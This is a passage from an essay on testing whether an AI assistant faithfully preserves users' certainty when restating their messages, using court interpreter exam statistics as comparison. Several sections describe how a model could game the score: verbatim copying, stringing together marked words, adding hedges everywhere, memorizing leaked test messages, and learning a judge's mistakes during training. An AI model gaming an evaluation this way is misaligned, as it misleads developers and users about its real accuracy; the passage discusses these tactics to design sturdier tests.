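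Averages cause similar problems in interpreter exams. New Jersey Courts' *Court Interpreter Oral Exam Statistics* gives results by language for 2017 to 2023. In consecutive interpreting, 33% of Vietnamese candidates reached 70%, compared with 16% of Mandarin candidates, even though the Mandarin candidates had the higher average (63% versus 59%). A court looking for interpreters needs to know how many people can do the job, and here the average is misleading.

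### Copying and other ways to game the score

An assistant could get a perfect score by returning the user's message unchanged, because the copy would keep every unit, add nothing and leave the user's degree of certainty intact. Copying may be what the user needs in a short hand-off note. But a 2,000-word "summary" of a 2,000-word chat is useless, and a word-for-word read-back doesn't test whether the assistant understood the user.

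The developer should therefore measure both whether each restatement was faithful and whether it served its purpose. For a summary, the developer could set a maximum length and check whether a staff member can find the customer's request in ten seconds. For a read-back, users could say whether it revealed a misunderstanding. The developer should also report how much of each restatement is copied text, without treating copying as an error in itself.

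A copied message is also a useful baseline for notes. If pasting the driver's 15 words into the mechanic's job sheet distorts nothing, but the assistant's version distorts one message in five, the developer needs a good reason to use the assistant's version.

Partial copying is harder to spot. A model might learn to collect the marked words without preserving the relationships between them. "Patient maybe took two, sister three, around nine, I think, not really there" contains nearly every word graders look for, but a nurse couldn't tell who was absent or what was doubtful. Graders should credit a unit only when it qualifies or describes the same thing as in the source.

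If the test counts only dropped hedges, a model could also appear to improve by adding hedges everywhere. It could record that a customer who wrote "I returned the van at six" "may have returned the van at around six", and the customer might lose an argument over a late fee as a result. The test needs plenty of both firm and doubtful claims, and it should penalize added certainty and added doubt equally.

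Finally, a model may have been trained on the test messages. Federal exam candidates must sign an oath of confidentiality, and the Judicial Council of California warned in 2010 that having few versions of an exam could expose its contents too widely. Such oaths don't prevent a model from memorizing test messages that get into its training data. Developers should keep some messages private, write new ones regularly and occasionally have graders score the unmarked words too. If a model does much better on marked words than on the rest, Hewitt's assumption that errors spread evenly no longer holds.

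### Results by dialect and fluency

An overall rate can also hide a group of users whom the assistant serves badly. Suppose that 150 of the 200 messages came from people writing standard English and 50 from people writing in another dialect or a second language. The 40 shifts might divide like this:

| Writers | Messages | Shifts in certainty | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 150 | 21 | 14% | 9% to 20% |
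| Other dialects and second-language English | 50 | 19 | 38% | 26% to 52% |
| All | 200 | 40 | 20% | 15% to 26% |

The overall figure is still 20%, but the assistant distorts the second group's messages nearly three times as often. Even this table combines fluent speakers of African American English with people who started learning English last year. They write differently, and a model may misread them for different reasons. A full report would separate them and give the direction of the shifts, since making one group sound surer and another more doubtful could affect them in opposite ways.

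To compare groups fairly, the developer needs messages with similar content. If second-language writers send longer complaints, the length could explain a difference in how accurately the assistant restates them. The developer could give people from each group the same situation, such as a van with soft brakes, and ask them to report it in their own words. This is better than having a model translate standard messages into a dialect, which could produce a caricature. People given the same situation may still express different amounts of doubt, so the comparison should account for the number of hedges in each message.

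People who use the dialect should help mark the units and grade the results. A grader who misreads the dialect, as many of the Philadelphia court reporters did, will reject a faithful restatement or approve an unfaithful one. The National Center for State Courts trains its graders to be open to regional and social variation, but those graders judge the candidate's rendition, while an assistant's graders mainly have to understand the source.

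New Jersey Courts leaves out languages with fewer than 15 examinees. An assistant's developer could likewise leave small groups out of a published table, but should then collect more messages from those groups. Otherwise the users the company knows least about would never appear in its results.

### Deciding whether to release a model

A company could refuse to release a model, or a new version of its instructions, until the model passes the test. It would have to decide in advance what counts as a pass. The state interpreter exam is an example to avoid. The Judicial Council of California found that the exam's 70% pass mark came from the federal exam and research in New Jersey, without a formal study of its own.

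The consortium had a better basis for the pass mark in its written exam. In 2004, a group of 53 judges, interpreters and program managers estimated how likely a barely qualified candidate was to answer each question correctly, and the average of such estimates gave the pass mark of 80%. A company could adapt this by asking nurses, mechanics and customers which errors they could tolerate in a note. They would probably accept a note that omits an "um" much more readily than one that omits an "I think".

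A pass mark of 70% or 80% would be too low for most notes, since an assistant can quote its source. One assistant may also handle far more statements than any interpreter could, so even a low error rate can affect many people.

The company should compare its limit with the upper end of the confidence interval, not with the observed rate. If it allows at most 20% distortion, there isn't enough evidence that the model with 40 shifts in 200 qualifies, because its true rate could be as high as 26%. The model should also have to meet the limit for each group of users separately, so that a good result for the majority can't make up for a bad one in another group.

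Testing for critical errors takes a much larger sample. If graders find none in 300 restatements, the company can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. But at 1%, a company that produces a million notes a month would still make 10,000 critical errors. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, it would need about 3,000 restatements with no critical errors. Few companies will want to pay people to read that many, so automatic measures will probably have to find the suspicious ones first. The company should then have people check a sample of the rest, because a measure that misses hedges would make the release look safer than it is.

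### Using the score in training

The same scores could help train the model. It would write several restatements of each message, the test would score them, and training would make the higher-scoring kind more likely. This might work better than instructing the model to preserve certainty, which reduced distortion in Belem's experiments but left much of it.

Training would also make the test's weaknesses matter much more. An ordinary model might copy too much or add unneeded hedges by accident, but training would reinforce these habits if they raised the model's score. The model could also learn the judge's mistakes. If the judge treats "states" as no firmer than "thinks", the model may start writing "states" everywhere, and the measured distortion would fall while the real distortion rose.

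Developers can reduce these risks by scoring usefulness and critical errors alongside certainty, and by penalizing each restatement separately for any shift in certainty. If the penalty were based on the average shift, overstating one user's certainty could cancel out understating another's. Developers should keep the release test separate from the training score, use different messages and a different judge for it, and have people grade part of it. If the training score keeps improving while the human grades stay the same, the model is learning to get higher scores from the judge without restating users any better, and developers should stop training until they fix the score.
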